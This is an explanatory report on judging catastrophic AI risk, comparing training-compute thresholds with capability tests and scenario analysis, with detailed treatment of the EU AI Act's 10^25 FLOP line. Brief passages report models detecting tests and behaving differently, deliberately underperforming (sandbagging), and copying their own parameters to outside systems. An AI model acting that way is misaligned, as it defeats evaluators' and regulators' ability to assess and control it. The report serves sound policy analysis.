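# Assessing catastrophic AI risk: capability tests and scenario analysis versus training-compute thresholds

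## What a compute threshold and a capability assessment each measure

A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect once the computation used to train an AI model exceeds a fixed amount. In a capability assessment, evaluators test what the finished model can do, and analysts work out how that ability could lead to mass harm. Governments and AI developers use both methods to decide which models need scrutiny or safeguards before release. The two can give different answers about the same model because a threshold measures the computation used to train it rather than what it can do.

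Compute thresholds and capability assessments are both attempts to judge catastrophic risk in advance. A rule needs a numerical definition of "catastrophic". One legal definition, which grew out of California's vetoed bill and the rules that followed, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Some writers reserve the word for far larger events. Both definitions describe harm in the world, so the number of training operations and the score on a capability test are only proxies for it.

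### Counting training compute

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done over the whole run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed, measured in operations per second, is a separate quantity that is easy to confuse with training compute.

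A rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers that a developer chooses before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, and for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, N must count only those active parameters.

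Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

One can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Llama's total is therefore about 200,000 A100-weeks, and more in practice, since chips run below their rated speed during training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs about 7 million dollars for a run of 10^25 operations and ten times that for 10^26. These figures assume a rental price they call rather optimistic and exclude staff costs. Training compute appeals to regulators largely because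 it is easy to calculate, a developer knows it roughly before spending the money, and university laboratories will rarely come near these totals.

Which operations to count is less settled. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage of training on a mass of data, partly because the later stages that refine a model usually added around 1 per cent to the compute when they wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. Since Heim and Koessler wrote, two other uses of compute have grown in relative importance: reinforcement learning, which is later training in which the model learns from rewards, and inference, which is running the trained model to answer or act.

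### From compute to capability to risk

Developers came to predict capability from compute because of scaling laws. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts, falls along a regular curve as training compute grows. A developer can fit this curve to small models and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Lower loss has tended to go with better results on practical tasks. Training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010, and the larger runs mostly produced the more capable models, so regulators could use compute as an early sign of capability.

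Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say that inferring risk from training compute relies on a chain of three correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these is tight, and they conclude that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Compute correlates with loss for a given design and training method. Better algorithms reach the same loss with fewer operations, so a fixed number of FLOP produces more capable models over time. The connection between loss and capability is looser. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas the abilities that matter for a catastrophe are narrow, such as finding flaws in software. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. On others, ability seemed to jump, though all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the jump. Developers can also add considerable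 capability after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such additions can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

Risk depends on much more than a model's capabilities. For misuse to occur, someone must want to misuse the model and be able to get access to it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and close accounts, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights (the file of trained parameters) for anyone to download. The training compute is the same in both cases. Safeguards such as filters and identity checks lower the risk without changing what the underlying model can do. Society also has its own defences, many of them unrelated to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, mentions controls on the materials needed for a biological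 attack. A model might also do harm of its own accord, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), proof that a system can complete a task is by itself little evidence of when it will attempt it.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a domain that matters for risk. It replaces the first two correlations with a measurement, but the third remains a correlation. That gap is the reason for scenario analysis and for the three kinds of threshold in use.

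### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure and recommend a different use for each. They propose a compute threshold, such as the European Union's 10^25 operations, as an initial filter. Models above it would get closer scrutiny and some precautions, including security against theft of the weights. A capability threshold describes a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. They propose this as the key trigger for further safeguards, up to a pause in development.

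A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

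Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold is the best of the three in theory, because harm is what the public cares about. It would also allow one standard across different dangers. Expected deaths can be compared whether they come from a cyberattack or a pathogen, whereas two capability thresholds that sound equally strict may allow very different amounts of risk. But risk is hard to estimate. Past incidents supply little data, and companies know their models while governments know more about the attackers. Older industries don't offer a single figure to copy either. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

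They therefore advise companies to use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then to rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model. Companies have adopted part of this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds in such policies as triggers for extra scrutiny and safeguards. Companies have done less to base these thresholds on risk. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so.

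### How tests and scenarios combine

The two main forms of capability evaluation are benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, which makes models easy to compare until most of them score near the top. In red-teaming, specialists probe a model more freely and adapt as they go. Their findings depend on who they are, how long they spend and which tools the model can use.

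A low score in either kind of test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Slight changes in the wording of a prompt can shift results considerably, as can giving the model tools or more inference compute. The effort to get a model's best performance is called capability elicitation, and a low score means little unless one knows how much elicitation the testers did.

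For misuse, a model's score matters less than its uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the resources available without it. A model that repeats information already in a library may pass an exam but give no uplift. The cleanest measurement compares people who have the model with people who do not, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Bengio and colleagues use the related term "marginal risk" for the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether that baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. The choice matters because, if the baseline includes every existing model, a series of developers can each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and report only a small increase in risk.

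Scenario analysis starts with a specified harm. Analysts describe a risk scenario, a chain of events that leads from an AI system's ability or behaviour to that harm, and consider what has to happen at each step. When they attach a probability or a quantity to every step, they have a risk model. Tests can supply some of the numbers. For the rest, analysts often rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists that is unrelated to capability elicitation. In one version, the Delphi method, a panel answers a series of questionnaires and works towards a consensus.

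Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that each has a 2 per cent chance of building the weapon, and that a group with the weapon has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 20 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. Suppose a trial then shows that help from a new model raises the chance of building the weapon to 6 per cent. If all 20 groups get that help, the expected number rises by 0.08 to 0.12 a year. If safeguards keep the help from 15 of them, it rises by 0.02 to 0.06, although the model's training compute and test result are the same in both cases.

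The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of up to 0.05 a year, a very lax limit chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Without safeguards, the model may then raise the chance of building the weapon to at most 4.5 per cent. That figure is a capability threshold derived from a risk threshold using a risk model, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The weakness is that the trial measured only one of the inputs. The number of groups is a judgement, and if there are 40 of them, the permitted level drops to 3.25 per cent.

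### Two errors and two objections

Any compute threshold can exclude a dangerous system (a false negative) or include a harmless one (a false positive). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the 10^26 set by a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. If the model deserved scrutiny, it was a false negative under the American threshold; otherwise, it was a false positive under the European one.

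How much harm a false positive does depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Notification and a round of tests are a bearable burden, and the tests can show that the model needs no further measures. A ban on release would be more serious. Heim and Koessler therefore want crude proxies to trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse, with heavier duties reserved for better evidence. Tests offer no similar remedy for a false negative, because no one is required to examine a model that falls below the threshold.

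Capability evaluations also make both errors, and their critics raise two objections relevant to how often this happens. One concerns validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to and predicts what happens outside it. A model might answer every question about software flaws and still fail to break into a defended network, or do badly in an artificial exercise but well when a skilled criminal uses it. Bengio and colleagues, who are not hostile to testing, report that shortcomings in benchmarking make validity hard to judge. They add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

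The other objection is that the results can be gamed. A company can pick tests that make its model look safer, or put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. A deceptive model could also underperform on purpose. Deliberate underperformance by the company or the model is called sandbagging. Risk estimates can be gamed too, because a company that may proceed only if the estimate is low has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, and different assessors for different steps of the scenario, to make it harder for anyone to push the total estimate towards the result they want.

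Training compute is harder to game in this way. A developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rule includes an independent technical way to check the reported figure, or to catch developers who get around the threshold, for example by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* plays down the danger of secret training runs, arguing that a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when it stands a good chance of being found out. That seems right for a large company with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't address distillation, where the developer may have no need to lie.

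Experts disagree about which measurement outsiders can check more easily. Heim and Koessler say compute is easier to check, because the firms that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, grants that compute facilities may allow such checks but notes that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk evaluation themselves. Whether they can depends largely on the test, since anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark but very few people can repeat weeks of red-teaming by weapons specialists.

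### Where the disagreement lies

Almost no one defends relying on compute thresholds alone or capability tests alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development, comes closest to relying on compute alone. It argues that evaluations cannot address unknown failure modes, so it makes compute the primary trigger, but it still uses evaluations to adjust the threshold over time. The California working group concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and, if regulators use them at all, may work best as an easily applied first filter. Some commenters on its draft wanted it to reject the thresholds more firmly and others called them useful and necessary, but all acknowledged that the thresholds have significant flaws.

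More papers take the middle position than any other. Pistillo and colleagues call the compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts it as a pre-screen but objects that existing thresholds don't cover inference compute. The agreement is slightly weaker than the number of papers suggests, because Koessler co-wrote both of the 2024 papers, and Heim co-wrote one of them as well as the article with Pistillo.

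Writers still disagree about which measurement should trigger duties and which should decide the safeguards. Compute can trigger duties earlier, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a capability evaluation needs a model to test. A duty to protect the weights during training has to apply before that evaluation is possible. Most of these writers would use capability evaluations to choose safeguards, because no measure closer to risk is reliable enough yet. But if only models above the compute threshold must be tested, developers don't have to test the models below it, which could show that the threshold is in the wrong place.

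## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed compute threshold now in force. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mainly to document the model and respect copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers and reduce those dangers. Models usually fall into this class because their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

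Systemic risk, as the Act defines it, covers more than catastrophe. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would qualify, and one that spreads biased decisions across a continent might too.

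### From a number to a legal class

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, updated to 27 July 2026, a model falls into the class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, and training compute is evidence of it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market) shows otherwise.

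*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the line. A provider with a lower estimate has to track the compute it actually uses in case the total crosses the line later.

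With its notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can also accept that the model is that capable but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, supports this second argument by reading Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that needs managing. This leaves a provider with few arguments. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

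To deal with false negatives, the Commission can designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results and its reach. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* counts only one of the criteria as connected to compute. That is formally correct, but compute is calculated by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens. A small model trained on little data would therefore score low on three criteria at once, and the case for designating it would have to rest on the others.

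Developers trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, because of its unusual inputs and outputs and its state-of-the-art ability in protein design. But Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that fails this test can still count if it is unusually general, but the Commission treats a model built only to simulate weather or physical systems as outside the rules. If the Commission considers a specialised biology model too narrow, the model could escape both the presumption and the designation power, even if it were more dangerous than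 any chatbot.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Under Article 51, the Commission can also amend the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when that is necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The article's examples of possible reasons for a change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

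### What goes into the total

The Commission's general principle is that providers should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. That includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. Any later training by the same provider counts towards the same model, even after release, so a company can't restart the count by giving a new version a new name. Heim and Koessler preferred a narrower count of pre-training compute alone, partly because developers fine-tune a model too often to keep remeasuring it.

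Synthetic data, text that an AI model writes for use in training, is a harder case. If the data is not public, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including whatever it threw away. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train another model of the same size. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

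Generation: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on the tokens kept: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 2.6 × 10^24 operations. If the developer could leave out the discarded text, the total would be 0.8 × 10^24. The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, the exemption would let a company remove the compute used to generate synthetic data from its total by publishing the data.

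The guidelines also exempt compute spent on safety tests and on failed experiments that taught the staff something. A more important exemption covers distillation, where the provider of the smaller model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger one. If a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10^24 on a small one distilled from it, the small one falls well below the 10^25 line, however much of its ability comes from the large one. The exemption is practical, because the developer of the small model may not know how much compute went into the larger one, but it leaves a large gap in a rule that is supposed to count everything that contributes to capability.

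When another company modifies a model, it becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so its threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. The most fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from one small robotics model, took about 14 per cent of the pre-training compute, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third. It expects modifications that large to change a model's risk significantly. They may well do so, but much smaller ones can too, because a little post-training can add a lot to a model's abilities, and stripping the safeguards out of a downloadable model takes far less than a third of its training compute.

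### What a provider above the line must do

A provider whose model crosses the line has four main additional duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A code of practice drawn up under the Act gives the details, including the risk scenarios a provider has to work through. Serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters, and the Commission's wording also covers a model copying its own parameters to an outside system.

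These duties last for the life of the model, so the provider must keep assessing risk throughout training, release and use, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

The threshold therefore determines who has to carry out a capability assessment, and the assessment determines which safeguards the model needs. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, and they judged that the Act mostly followed their approach. But a company that crosses the threshold with a harmless model has to do more than notify the Commission. It has to start evaluating and securing the model without waiting for the Commission's answer.

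### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. Companies need an easily measured number to know in advance whether a rule applies to them, but the rule should also catch dangerous models, and measures closely tied to risk are usually harder to obtain. Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a large platform isn't necessarily harmful.

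The claim that compute is easy to measure holds up fairly well. The Commission accepts estimates based on either the model's size and data or its chip usage. One of its examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips rated at 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips achieved half that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. An estimate may be off by 30 per cent, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the line. When the largest runs grow fourfold a year, though, 30 per cent is a little over two months' growth. Deciding which operations to count can matter far more, as the synthetic data example shows.

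A developer also knows the figure early, because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that a company should notify when it commits resources to pre-training. Having this information before capability tests can be run is the strongest part of the case for a compute threshold. The argument is less convincing for later training, because a company may decide on another round of reinforcement learning months after release, and a model that started below the line can end up above it.

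Outside checks are possible but depend on cooperation. Confirmation from firms that rent out chips doesn't help much when a developer owns its data centres. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods of estimation, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips. If the two methods give very different totals, something is wrong. A small difference shows less, because the hardware-based estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. The Commission assumes 50 per cent efficiency in its examples, and an auditor who assumed 40 per cent would get a total a fifth lower. The figures for both methods also usually come from the developer.

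Working out whether a model crosses the line clearly takes little work compared with weeks of testing by specialists. The broad counting rule adds some bookkeeping that Heim and Koessler had hoped to avoid. Heim has since changed his position, or at least his recommendation. In the study he co-wrote with Erben, they propose counting by default all compute that directly changes a deployed model's parameters, with specified exclusions.

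The last claim is that the threshold spares small developers. It did spare most universities and start-ups in 2024, when Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of that size cost about 7 million dollars in chip time. But a fixed threshold protects small companies a little less every year, because computation is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about 3.5 million dollars by the second half of 2026 and under 2 million two years later. Staff and failed experiments cost extra, so hobbyists still couldn't afford one.

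A compute threshold is useful only if compute tracks capability. Erben and colleagues say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of synthetic data and inference compute. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and advise against using it to track a particular level of ability over time.

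### Why the line catches more models each year

In December 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of models with systemic risk as "a handful of companies". The figure is old and counts companies rather than models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders who try to count the models have to estimate the training compute of many of them. Erben and colleagues noted that, among the developers of reasoning models they named, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

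The number of models in the class will probably rise. If a developer's training runs grow fourfold a year, the trend that Heim and Koessler report for the largest runs, a company at 10^24 FLOP reaches the threshold in about 20 months. At the same rate, a developer starting from a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 6 × 10^26 after two, about 60 times the threshold. These figures are extrapolations, but even at half that pace a run of 10^25 FLOP would soon be unexceptional. Falling prices also allow new developers to reach the threshold, and models already on the market stay in the class unless the Commission removes them.

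The law defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. As it rises, the presumption that a model just above 10^25 operations has such capabilities becomes less accurate, and the model's provider could reasonably argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, which should make this argument easier for models only slightly above it. If the Commission wants to keep the number of models covered to 10 or 20, it will eventually have to raise the threshold or accept many of these arguments.

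Raising the threshold could exempt models that are still dangerous, which matters more for catastrophic risk than for market regulation. A model able to help with a biological weapon is no less able to do so after a competitor releases a stronger one. Society may have adapted by then, with better defences or controls on materials, but someone has to check. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in both directions. It might need to be lowered because better algorithms allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute. It might need to be raised if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk, or because the burden on smaller companies grows as compute gets cheaper.

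### Capability criteria and the start of enforcement

The first substantial revision of the Act kept the 10^25 threshold in Article 51. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment and credit. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

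The more developed proposals for measuring capability directly come from the 2025 collection of outside studies to which Erben and colleagues contributed. The Joint Research Centre published the collection, but the editors state that the recommendations are not the Commission's position. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* would combine scores from several benchmarks into one measure, weighting them using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The authority would then choose a reference model, whose score would become the threshold. This would catch a capable model that needed little compute, including a distilled one. But the suggested benchmarks test general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so the combined score would still be a proxy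 for any specific danger.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a more direct measure of danger by adding safety benchmarks, such as tests for hacking and for chemical and biological threats, to a capability trigger. It acknowledges that such benchmarks are still developing. Another of the studies, which CADE describes in *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, would count how many people use a model. Reach is a sensible measure for biased outputs or a failure that affects millions of users at once, but it is of little use for assessing the risk of a biological attack, for which one user may be enough. All of these measures would come too late to identify risky models as early as the compute threshold does, though they could supplement it.

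Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Under the guidelines, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. The Commission can also demand information and order a company to reduce a risk.

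Two months is too short to judge how well these powers work. When enforcement began, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission also expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first and plans to allow for that. For every model that crosses the line, the unit has to judge another set of test results, and perhaps a provider's argument that the model should not be in the class. If the threshold stays at 10^25, that workload will grow as training runs get larger, whether or not the additional models are dangerous.

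## Reasoning models and cheaper training: capability without more training compute

The European threshold covers more models every year, but it can miss capable ones. Since late 2024, developers have been able to make a model much better at some tasks with little extra training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI illustrates this with two OpenAI models in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the ordinary chat model GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and the reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and o1 scored 95 per cent.

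Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training for o1 took less than 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. If OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training, the scores would hardly have changed. This is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. The comparison also mixes two changes, since o1 had more training and uses more computation for each answer.

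DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reasoning training. That training took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training, which is much more than the guess for o1 but still little for such a large gain.

### Reasoning training and inference compute

In reasoning training, a developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, working through intermediate steps. An automatic checker scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write longer solutions, correct its mistakes and try other approaches. The method needs a good pre-trained model to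 start from and works best where answers are easy to check. Checking whether a laboratory procedure would work is much harder than checking whether a program runs, so a large gain in coding need not mean an equal gain in biology.

Longer solutions use more inference compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations on a 500-token answer and 10^16 on a 50,000-token one. Generating 100 of the longer answers so a user can keep the best takes about 10^18. The model's training compute is the same in all three cases, so a threshold based only on training compute does not distinguish them.

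Tools can also improve a model without further training. Epoch AI reports that o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, did significantly better with tools than without. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programming assistant by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

Inference compute can add only so much capability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough of it might make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. But it also describes plateaus. A GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, and researchers need considerable time to get past a plateau. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with inference compute, but it offers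 no measurements to support those figures. Users also pay for inference compute each time they use it, so it helps a government or a rich company more than a small group of criminals.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it later trained R1-Zero, in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the amount of training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb then gives:

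C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold of 10^25. The calculation leaves out later training and any synthetic data, but those would have had to use twice as much compute as the pre-training to reach the threshold. Adding R1-Zero's reasoning training, which used a fifth of the pre-training compute, raises the total only to about 3.9 × 10^24. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold, but this is a mistake because most of those operations were never performed.

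In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and code, although Llama had used more than 11 times as much training compute. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* says that the finished model matched or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time, and cost about 5.5 million dollars to train. These general benchmarks don't show whether the model could help anyone build a weapon. But the European presumption concerns general capability, and by that standard the threshold missed a model close to the best of its day.

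OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-number GPT than for the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

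Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and Anthropic's models were already ahead in coding.

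GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although it used less training compute. Any threshold between their two training totals would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months and were unlikely to sustain that pace for much more than a year, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research computing, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

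### How fast a fixed line erodes

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first needed C operations needs C / g^t after t years. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Three years later it needs:

At threefold a year: 10^26 / 3^3 = 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

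At sixfold a year: 10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Both totals are below the European threshold. The compute needed for the capability falls below it after about 25 months in the first case and 15 months in the second. Chips also get cheaper over the same period. At the prices and trend that Heim and Koessler reported, the chip time for the original run costs about 70 million dollars. Three years later, at the threefold rate, the chip time for the same capability would cost about 1 million dollars.

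Both rates have support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold in its own calculation and cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that gives a range of twofold to sixfold. To work out whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, which differ by an order of magnitude. One of them, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7-fold a year.

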